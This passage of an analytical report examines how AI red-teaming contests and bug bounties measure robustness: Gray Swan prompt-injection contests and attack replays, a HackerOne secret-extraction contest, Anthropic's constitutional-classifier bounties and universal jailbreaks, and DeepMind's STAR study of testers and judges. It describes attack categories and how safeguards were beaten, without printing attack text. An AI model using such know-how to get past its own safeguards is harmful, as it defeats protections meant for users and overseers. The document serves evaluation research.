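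When a model enters a contest can also affect its result. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest near the end, received only 13,958 attempts and finished with an attack success rate of 2.50%, sixth best of the 22 models. Zou and colleagues caution that its late introduction may have inflated that rate. By then, participants had practiced for weeks and had methods that worked on other models, whereas the earlier models' totals included participants' first, less skilled attempts.

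Participants chose scenarios as well as models, which also affects the ranking. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts when operating a computer and 8.9% when calling tools. Some of its rivals could not process images, so they never faced the computer scenarios. According to the organisers, Gemini would still have ranked last without those scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

In the 2025 results, Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, yet a leading contestant told Gray Swan that indirect injections were the hardest category. Both could be true if beginners mostly stayed with direct chat and left the indirect scenarios to more capable people. But one person's impression is weak evidence for that, and the agents may have been worse at resisting instructions planted in their data.

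Differences between testers could explain the small gaps in the published ranking, but probably not the large ones. If Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally robust, Gemini's attackers would have had to succeed 17 times as often as Opus's, on average, through skill alone. The eight attacker models compared in the first section differed by factors of about four and eight against a single target, and individual attackers should differ more than crowds of 130 or more. Even if a few participants dominated, a factor of 17 is hard to attribute to the testers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, a gap that a crowd 30% more successful could produce. Differences between testers could also explain the gaps between many adjacent models in the 2025 table, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.61% without extended reasoning and 1.47% with it.

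### Replaying the attacks on every model

The organisers' fourth reason is the strongest because it addresses the problem in the invented example. In a transfer test, researchers take attacks that worked on one model and replay them against others, so all the models face the same attacks regardless of who wrote them or which model the writer preferred.

For the 2026 test, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on the 13 contest models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, failing against 2.5% of the attacks. Attack success rates were higher than in the contest because every attack in the set had already beaten at least one model. The other Claude models also did well, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models. The open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models generally did worse. This ranking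 broadly matches the one from the contest.

The weakest models ranked differently in the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly the worst in the contest, failed against 45% of the replayed attacks, while Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, failed against 53% and Nova 1 Premier against 51%. Someone choosing between Gemini and Qwen would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests. With more than 2,600 attacks, the eight-point difference between the two models is too large to be chance, although attacks by the same author are not fully independent.

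The mix of scenarios may be part of the reason. Only 230 of the replayed attacks, or 9%, involved operating a computer, Gemini's weakest area, while the contest's published margins of error imply that such scenarios made up nearly a fifth of the attempts there. Participants may also have attacked Gemini more skillfully once they saw that it could be beaten, or found attacks that worked especially well on Gemini but made up only a small part of the replayed set. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the last two depend on what the testers chose to do.

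Of the 2,679 attacks replayed from the contest, 1,888 (about 70%) had originally succeeded against seven of the more vulnerable models, including 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 44 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other, more vulnerable models. A set drawn equally from all 13 models would therefore have produced higher attack success rates for the strong models, and perhaps a different order among the weak ones.

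Testers' preference for one target can therefore bias the transfer test as well. Suppose the 240 successful attacks on model A and the 80 on model B in the invented example are pooled. The two models are equally robust, but each attack works again 60% of the time on the model it was developed against and 40% of the time on the other. A then fails against 176 of the 320 attacks, or 55%, and B against 144, or 45%. The false gap shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to 1.2, but A, the model testers preferred to attack, still looks weaker. In the real test, the limit of nine attacks per combination reduced this imbalance but did not remove it, and the organisers scored each model on a set that included the attacks developed against it.

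Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Zou and colleagues also found in 2025 that attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on others. The organisers of the 2026 contest suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which models share. Dziemian concludes that an attacker who can break the most robust model can probably break the rest.

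The testers' skill might also explain this result. Very few attempts on Opus succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably among the best in the contest. Their attacks might have transferred well even if they had written them for a weaker model. Separating the effect of the target model from the effect of the attacker would require comparing attacks that the same person developed on strong and weak models. Even that comparison would be imprecise, because only 44 of the attacks were developed on Opus.

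A replay also prevents human testers from using one of their main skills, which is changing their approach after seeing a reply. Some of the original attacks in the 2025 transfer tests were conversations of several turns. For these, Zou and colleagues kept the conversation up to the attacker's last message, including the first model's earlier replies, and let the new model continue from there. The new model might not have given those earlier replies itself, and the attacker could not adapt to the way it refused. A low transfer rate is therefore stronger evidence that a model resists those texts than that it would resist the people who wrote them.

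### Attacks that failed on a second try

In the 2026 test, the organisers also reran each attack on the model it had originally beaten. Many attacks failed the second time, which shows that success is not a fixed property of the attack and the model. At least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families, and the organisers describe the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL as similar.

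This happens partly because a model's answers vary by chance, and selecting attacks because they succeeded once makes it worse. Imagine 1,000 different attacks, of which 100 work half the time and 900 work 5% of the time. A single run of each would give about 50 successes from the good attacks and 45 from the poor ones. If those 95 attacks were run again, the good ones would succeed about 25 times and the poor ones about twice, so only 29% of the first run's successes would repeat. The model would be the same in both runs, but many of the first run's successes came from poor attacks that happened to work that time.

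Contest participants make this selection stronger when they resubmit the same text until it succeeds. They have an incentive to do this because one success is enough for the prize. The organisers judged each attack on a single run per model because repeating hundreds of thousands of attempts was impractical, and they acknowledge that this may make the results unreliable.

Running each attack only once distorts a model's overall attack success rate less than the result for any one attack. Over 10,000 attempts, lucky successes and unlucky failures largely cancel out, so the average stays close to what repeated runs would give. Single runs matter more for measures that count a scenario as lost after one successful attack. In the main contest, attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Some of the 13 may rest on one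 or two lucky runs, and more persistent attackers might have added others in the same way.

Reruns also affect the transfer result for Opus. Its 2.5% failure rate on 2,679 attacks amounts to about 67 failures. If at least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked again, they account for at least 22 of those failures, about a third. In that case, Opus failed against at most 1.7% of the attacks that participants had developed on other models. Its lead over the other models therefore holds for this set of attacks, but very few of the attacks came from people who had already found a way past Opus.

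### Later contests and a changing pool of testers

Gray Swan planned to repeat the injection contest every quarter with new scenarios and newer models. The largest later round was Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which ran until 2 November 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. That is seven and a half times the prize money of the contest published in March, enough to attract different people or lead the same people to spend more hours on it.

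The pool of attackers was also changing for other reasons. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents require more technical work, such as setting up a test environment and hiding text where the agent will find it. If attacks succeed less often against a newer model than they did against its predecessor a year earlier, part of the difference may be that skilled attackers like the lawyer have stopped competing.

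The shift could also make models look weaker. If casual entrants leave and the experts stay, the average attempt gets better. In one set of Gray Swan results, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers ever succeeded. If some of the other 3,329 left, the count would include fewer failures and the same number of successes.

Developers also test new models with Gray Swan's automated attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as trained partly on attacks from the Arena, so the best contestants influence testing outside the contests too.

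In the newest contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, attack success rates for 24 models ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not directly comparable with the 1.47% and 6.49% of 2025, because the totals on Gray Swan's tracker count each user message as an attempt, whereas the 2025 ranking counted whole chats. A chat that succeeds on the fifth message is one success in one attempt under the 2025 method, but one in five under the newer one, so the same people attacking the same model could produce very different rates.

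## Tests with rising difficulty: the Anthropic classifier challenges and a 2025 hacking contest

Who tests a target hardly matters when nearly everyone can break it, but when very few people can, adding or losing one tester may decide whether it looks secure. Tests with several tasks show what happens between these extremes, because the same people attempt both the easy tasks and the hard ones.

### A ten-day contest with eleven challenges

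HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In September 2025, it and Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, held a contest in attacking AI systems. In most of the 11 challenges, players had to get a chatbot to reveal information it was supposed to protect. Bozdemir and Bertollo write in *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne* that everyone played alone and the only prizes were merchandise.

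Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) call these 217 the active players and report how many people solved each challenge.

| Challenge | Players who solved it | Share of active players |
|---|---|---|
| Re-Cars AI (introductory) | 213 | 98% |
| Leaks Premium | 182 | 84% |
| GrandMonty AI | 182 | 84% |
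| AllSafe Tickets | 182 | 84% |
| Cosmic Crisis | 175 | 81% |
| CruiseList AI | 169 | 78% |
| Stock Signals | 168 | 77% |
| Auction Chat | 153 | 71% |
| Pump Signals AI | 139 | 64% |
| GATE Chat | 133 | 61% |
| Performance Crossroads (final) | 74 | 34% |

The 98% for the introductory challenge is high partly because only people who solved at least one challenge count as active players, which leaves out anyone who tried the first challenge, failed and left. Among all registrants, 42% solved the first challenge and 15% solved the last, but the registrants include people who never started.

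The players differed a great deal. At these rates, about 17 people would have solved all of the first ten challenges if solving one had no bearing on solving another, but 123 did. All 123 tried the final challenge, and 72 (59%) solved it. Of the 94 players who missed at least one of the first ten, 47 tried the final challenge and two solved it.

The introductory challenge barely separated these two groups, since 90 of the 94 weaker players solved it too. Differences between players therefore mattered much more on the hardest challenge, at least when results are scored as pass or fail. On easier tasks, players differed in speed. The median player solved a challenge about 19 minutes after first opening one, while 158 players took less than an hour and 11 took more than a day.

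A pass-or-fail result also hides differences between testers when the test is too hard for all of them. If nobody had solved the final challenge, the strongest players would have looked the same as the weakest. Anthropic's tests of its safety filters came close to this.

### An invited bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that screen what a user sends to another model and what that model writes back. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output classifier checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

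The filters are mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues consider these the most dangerous because someone without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

Anthropic first tested the filters in 2024 through a bug bounty for invited testers. In February 2025 it opened a demonstration to the public and published the results in a blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

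| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 800 applications, 405 people invited | Open to anyone |
| Testers | 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed the first level |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours by the 339, over 10,000 in all |
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters for chemical weapons |
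| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons, one per level |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | An automated grader, with repeated tries |
| Top reward | $15,000 per report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answers to every question | No single report | Four participants |
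| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, because the bounty result concerns single reports, while people in the demonstration could pass different levels with different methods. Of the four people who passed all eight levels, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case and two had neither. The closest comparison is therefore one universal jailbreak in the demonstration against none in the bounty.

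Anthropic also chose and counted the two groups of testers differently. Applicants to the bounty answered open-ended questions, and Claude 3 Opus graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers, most of whom had attacked language models before. It counted them as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. The figure of 339 for the demonstration includes only people who had already had some success, as does the number of active players in the September contest.

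The bounty's target was probably harder to break. Sharma and colleagues set the prototype so strictly that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, too much for a real product. Bounty testers also got less feedback from the grader. They had one retry per report, while Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that passing the demonstration's sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. Better feedback could explain the demonstration's universal jailbreak even if its testers were no more skilled than the bounty's.

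When Anthropic published the bounty result, the software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Testers found several such jailbreaks. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. When answers had to be about as detailed as that model's, the best tester got answers to six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues believe the half-detail scores exaggerate the danger, because some testers scored points with very long answers or with harmless-sounding rewordings that lost the purpose of the question.

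They also discounted one report of an apparent universal jailbreak, which had worked because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged the answer. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the filter, but it would count as a break in a test of the whole system.

### Panel size and the meaning of a clean result

Suppose a share *q* of all possible testers could break a system, and a developer recruits *n* testers at random. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated tries of one attack. If *q* is 2%, the chance is 33% with 20 testers, 87% with 100 and 99.8% with 300. Two developers with equally weak systems could therefore report opposite results because one hired 20 testers and the other hired 300. The formula assumes that each tester is an independent random draw from the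 same population, and that anyone who could break the system has the time and motivation to do so.

The same formula shows how much a clean result rules out. If none of 183 randomly chosen testers succeeds, the share who could succeed may still be as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence. In the demonstration, one of the 339 people who passed the first level found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a random panel of 183 would find none 58% of the time. If the rate is calculated over all 13,960 users instead, the panel would find none almost 99% of the time. The bounty's clean result and the demonstration's single universal jailbreak could therefore have come from equally robust systems.

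Inviting people for their skill should raise *q*, the chance that a given tester can break the system. If selection doubled *q* from 2% to 4%, the chance that a panel of 20 includes someone who can break the system would rise from 33% to 56%. But selection helps only if it finds people with the skills this target requires, and a written application may be a poor guide to those. If nobody on an invited panel succeeds, we can't use that result to estimate how many members of the public could.

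Testers who share methods are less likely to find a break than the same number of independent testers. If 100 independent testers each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If they instead belong to ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group knows the same attacks and so succeeds or fails together, the chance falls to 18%, the same as for ten independent testers. But people who combine partial discoveries may succeed where each would have failed alone. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the demonstration's winners as four teams, and the team with the universal jailbreak had two members.

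Repeating a test with the same people has a similar drawback. Anthropic began a follow-up bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, by bringing back researchers from the first one. Their experience was useful, but two tests that find no flaws are weaker evidence if some of the same people took part in both.

### Later versions of the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. An attack that gets all eight answered to that standard is called universal.

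| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two such filters, with a cheap one screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The oldest of these systems had the same basic design as the one that survived the 2024 bounty, but it was far less strict, refusing less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against it, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The 2024 result evidently did not hold for a version that people could use.

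The third system gives the most direct evidence that a clean result depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that is fairly weak evidence of an improvement. At the oldest system's rate per query, testers would have found 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. The fall in high-risk vulnerabilities is a little more convincing. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 on average, and one or none only 12% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, so they understate the uncertainty, as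 happened with the templates in the 2022 crowdworker data.

Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes should have helped the testers, which makes a fall in successes more impressive. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2024 bounty, testers succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four, so changing the questions could by itself change the result substantially.

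Summaries tend to omit details like these. Anthropic says in its account of the newer filters that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. The invited bounty found none, so Anthropic is apparently referring to the public demonstration.

Some later results involve no panel of testers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model's export. As with any result from a fixed set of attacks, the figure is of little use for estimating how many people could find a new jailbreak.

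Once somebody publishes a method, it matters less how many people can find it on their own. A draft scale that Anthropic released for rating cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. One of its four scores, "discoverability", is highest for a technique that is already public and zero for one that takes months of specialist work. Publishing a jailbreak could therefore move it from the bottom of that score to the top, even if the model and everyone's skill stayed the same.

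### Why so few people finished

Four of the 339 people finished, which could have happened even if all of them were equally able. If each had a 53% chance of passing each of the seven remaining levels, about four would be expected to finish. The number of finishers alone therefore doesn't show that only a few people had the skill. Anthropic's account of its grading implies that six people passed the seventh level, so most of the losses came before the last level.

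A series of levels magnifies any differences in skill. Someone with an 80% chance at each level would pass all seven 21% of the time, compared with 0.8% for someone with a 50% chance. The first person is 1.6 times as likely to pass a single level but about 27 times as likely to pass all seven. This assumes that success on one level does not affect the chance of success on the next, which is wrong for anyone who has found a universal jailbreak.

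Lack of time is at least as plausible an explanation as lack of skill for why so few people finished. Anthropic estimates that the four finishers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That leaves about 3,500 hours for the other 335 people, or a little over ten hours each. At most 106 of them could have spent 33 hours on it, so at least 229 stopped before reaching the fastest finisher's time. The 13,621 people who never passed the first level spent about half an hour each on average. These totals don't show who ran out of time, who got bored and who stopped because they were making no progress.

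The bounty's active testers spent about 26 hours each on average, more than twice as long as the 339, and still found no universal jailbreak. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they failed, although the estimates depend on testers' own reports of their hours. The stricter filters and the limit on retries are more likely explanations.

The September contest gives better evidence of whether players failed the final challenge or lost interest, because Bozdemir and colleagues recorded who opened it. Of the 143 active players who did not solve it, 47 never opened it and 96 tried and failed. All 47 had missed at least one earlier challenge. If they had tried the final challenge and done as well as the other players who had missed one, about two more people would have solved it, raising the solve rate from 34% to 35%. The solve rate therefore mostly reflects how hard the challenge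 was for these players, though some of the 96 may have given up early.

The effect of money is harder to isolate. Anthropic announced the demonstration's prizes on its third day, and all four finishers finished on the sixth and seventh days. The prizes may have kept them going, but hardly anyone could have finished before the announcement, because the work took at least 33 hours. The bounty paid for partial success, while the demonstration's advertised prizes went only to the first people to pass every level, so a tester stuck halfway had more reason to submit something in the bounty and to quit in the demonstration.

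Rewards clearly affected how far testers pushed each answer. In the demonstration, testers could move on as soon as the grader passed their answer. On six of the eight questions, the average successful answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark, well below the average for an unguarded model. Anthropic takes this partly as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable, but acknowledges that testers had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed. With a higher pass mark, some testers would have gone further and others would have failed, but the scores don't show how many.

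Anthropic could help show how much time mattered by publishing the hours spent and highest level reached by each person who did not finish, since it already estimates effort from its usage logs. If people who spent 40 hours were still stuck on the third level, lack of skill would be a likelier explanation than lack of time. Measuring the effect of rewards would require a new test that randomly assigns different prizes to testers who face the same target.

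## Structured instructions and matched judges: the STAR study

In Anthropic's 2022 study and the Gray Swan contests, testers largely chose what to attack, so the results partly reflected their preferences. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to remove that influence by having a program write separate instructions on what to attack for every conversation. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, the SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming, which also controls who judges the result.

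### How STAR assigns the work

The program filled in a template with up to five parameters. One was a rule from the target chatbot's content policy that the tester should try to make the chatbot break. Others were how aggressive to be (low, medium or high) and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Testers chose their own topic before they began. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the program also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

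The program chose the values at random, so testers could not fill the dataset with a favourite subject, and groups that nobody would have thought of still got their share of attacks. Weidinger and colleagues also paid by time, so testers, unlike the MTurk workers of 2022, had no reason to rush.

Two annotators then read each conversation, rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their ratings in writing. For attacks on a demographic group, both annotators normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator, who had to meet the same matching rules, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating.

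Arbitration did not cover every disagreement. If one annotator chose "probably broke the rule" and the other chose "probably didn't", their ratings were only one step apart, so they did not go to an arbitrator, even though a yes-or-no count would put them on opposite sides. The researchers kept all the ratings, so others can count them differently.

The study had 313 participants in the United States. 225 attacked the chatbot and 286 annotated or arbitrated, and many did both. The attackers produced 8,360 conversations, about 37 per person, which lasted 12 minutes on average.

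Random assignment also allowed a fair comparison of how the chatbot treated different demographic groups. Its tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by both race and gender was not simply the sum of its tendencies for race and gender separately. For instance, it was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. In an open-ended exercise, that pattern could have come from which groups testers chose to target.

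### Coverage compared with open-ended red teaming

To see whether the instructions steered testers as intended, Weidinger and colleagues compared up to 4,000 STAR conversations with similar numbers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. A program sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. The percentages below come from the published counts.

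| | STAR | Anthropic 2022 | DEF CON 2023 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | Gender and race bias (25%) | Help with malicious acts (21%) | Refusals and AI training (18%) | Advice and recommendations (30%) |
| Three largest clusters together | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Images and software | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

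STAR's testers concentrated on bias, racism and medical topics, as their instructions told them to. Testers in the two open-ended exercises also clustered, but around subjects that nobody had made a main aim. Structured instructions gave the researchers control over the subject matter but not a wider spread of topics, since STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than those from either open-ended exercise.

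The comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the exercises also differed in their testers, target models and dates. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that differences in the chatbots' writing styles may have affected the clusters.

The last two rows of the table address a common worry that structured instructions keep testers from finding problems nobody expected. Nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged concerned ordinary advice, a subject that STAR's testers hardly touched. Testers who were free to try it hardly touched it either, so red teamers may not behave like ordinary users, whatever their instructions. The gap is also partly technical, because STAR's testers could not upload files.

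### What matching changed

Weidinger and colleagues tested matching separately for judges and attackers. For judges, they had some conversations about a group rated by outsiders on purpose.

| Share of conversations rated as breaking the rule | Outsiders | Group members | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | under 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

For both rules together, group members found a violation in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with rates of about 41% on each rule, so the true gap is probably closer to six points than fifteen. The gap comes mainly from hate speech. Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both group members and outsiders, so the two mostly rated different conversations.

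The written reasons suggest where group members and outsiders disagreed. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often accepted a disclaimer as enough, but they also seemed more willing to blame the chatbot for not challenging a user's offensive remark.

The researchers planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its own members, whom they expected to know the relevant slurs and stereotypes better. Members got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, and outsiders 29%. When breaking any rule counted, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

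That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a p-value of 0.30 implies that members could plausibly have done anywhere from about 9 points worse to 3 points better on the assigned rule. The result for any rule needs even more caution, because the annotators rated only the assigned rule and the rest of the count probably relies on the testers' own verdicts. Members may have attacked no better than outsiders but recognised more of the replies as harmful.

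### Disagreement as error and as information

Matched judges still disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. These values are not clearly better than the 2022 kappa values of 0.32 to 0.55, though the tasks differed too much for a close comparison.

Whether this is a failure depends on why people disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be vague, or people may hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with a vague policy, but differences in values call for a decision about whose view should count.

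STAR has examples of all three causes of disagreement. To guard against misunderstanding, its form reminded annotators to judge the chatbot and not the user. Annotators disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes "promotes" them, which a clearer rule could settle. The gap between group members' and outsiders' judgments of hate speech looks more like a difference in experience or values. Oesterling and colleagues warn that the last two causes are hard to tell apart, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

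The case for treating disagreement as error is that people sometimes misread, tire or click at random, and that a developer eventually needs a yes or no. Keeping every label would keep those mistakes. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use a statistical model that draws on annotators' backgrounds to discard unreliable labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On artificial data, where the right answers were known, the model recovered them better than traditional ways of combining labels.

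However, averaging can hide consistent differences that more careful work would not remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third attended to culture. An average of their scores would describe an approach that none of them held. The psychiatrists were rating ordinary responses, but the finding complicates STAR's use of professionals, since a different doctor might have had good reasons for a different verdict.

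Demographic labels capture only part of such differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) studied how people rate generated images and found that the largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters. A Black rater gave the higher harm score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would presumably mean no difference. Matching by group is worthwhile if gaps like this occur for the most important harms, but one member's view still can't represent everyone's in the group.

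A success rate should be reported with the mix of judges behind it. At STAR's rates for hate speech, a panel made up equally of members and outsiders would report about 45%, and one with a tenth of its judges from the group about 42%, even if nobody on either panel made a mistake. Reporting members' and outsiders' judgments separately avoids this problem when enough people are available. STAR's researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted, so those groups received fewer attacks.

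### What tighter instructions cost

Weidinger and colleagues concede that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under detailed instructions, and suggest giving them the parameters only as a starting point. They also limited the parameters to five because people can keep only a limited amount in mind.

Feffer and colleagues measured how the level of detail in instructions affected attack success in their simulated exercise, which used 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they added a specific example. The differences were larger for some kinds of harm and some models. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% when the instructions named only the general category to 5.3% when they specified making a particular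 poison. For psychological harm across all five targets, attacks succeeded most often with the most specific instructions, at 22.7%.

A lower success rate under specific instructions isn't necessarily a loss, because a tester told only to find "physical harm" can settle for something mild, while one assigned a particular poison has to attempt what the developer most wants to prevent. Feffer and colleagues counted successes of varying severity together and did not count how many new kinds of failure each set of instructions revealed. They also used a language model as the attacker. The study shows that instructions change the success rate, but leaves open how much specific instructions reduce what human testers discover.

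Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, found signs that some structure can widen a search. They added invented characters, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, to a program that rewrites attacks. The attacks succeeded more often without becoming less varied, although the gain depended on the character. Eleven industry practitioners then used a version that let them write their own characters. The program's suggestions gave them ideas they would not have had otherwise, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. They were also more reluctant to escalate when they wrote a character in the first person, so the wording of an exercise can change how far testers are willing to go. The findings from the practitioners are only suggestive, because there were eleven of them and no comparison group.

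There is less evidence on testers' real backgrounds. The twenty testers in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who face prejudice in hiring and even in marriage. They turned experiences of discrimination into attacks on a chatbot, which caused them some stress and worsened how they saw their own group. But no outsiders attempted the same task, so the study can't show that the experience made them better attackers. The researchers turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, which was sensible but may have excluded some of the people with the most relevant experience.

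Structured instructions also give more influence to whoever writes them. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets and found that their professional backgrounds shaped whether they saw the work as exploration or as classification. Two practitioners with different backgrounds could write very different templates for the same chatbot, and each template would steer every tester who used it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that similar templates would make separate exercises easier to compare. This is plausible, but they did not repeat STAR with a second panel to see whether the results held.

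### Fixed attacks, fixed answers and a different judge

In STAR, changing the judges had a clearer effect than changing the attackers. Automated testing allows a stricter check of the judges' effect, because a program can save a model's answers and have several judges mark the same ones. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie*. They tested only one scanner, the open-source Garak, which sends prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack.

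Of Garak's own judges, 82% follow fixed rules, such as looking for particular words. Such a rule can count a refusal as a successful attack because the model repeated a forbidden word while refusing. The researchers ran 25 types of attack on three models (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 answers. They then had a language model, Grok-4.1, judge those answers again.

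The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers for 22 of the 25 types of attack, and on more than half of answers for six types. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% and was highest for attacks that try to make a model support false claims.

Two judges can disagree on many individual answers and still arrive at similar success rates. If they differ on 33 of 100 answers and the same judge marks all 33 as successes, their rates are 33 points apart. If one judge marks 17 of those answers as successes and the other marks the remaining 16, the rates are only one point apart. The study's headline figure is that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. Erez and colleagues set the width of each interval by how often Grok disagreed with a third judge, GPT-5.2, so the interval shows how far the rate could move, and the actual shift may be smaller.

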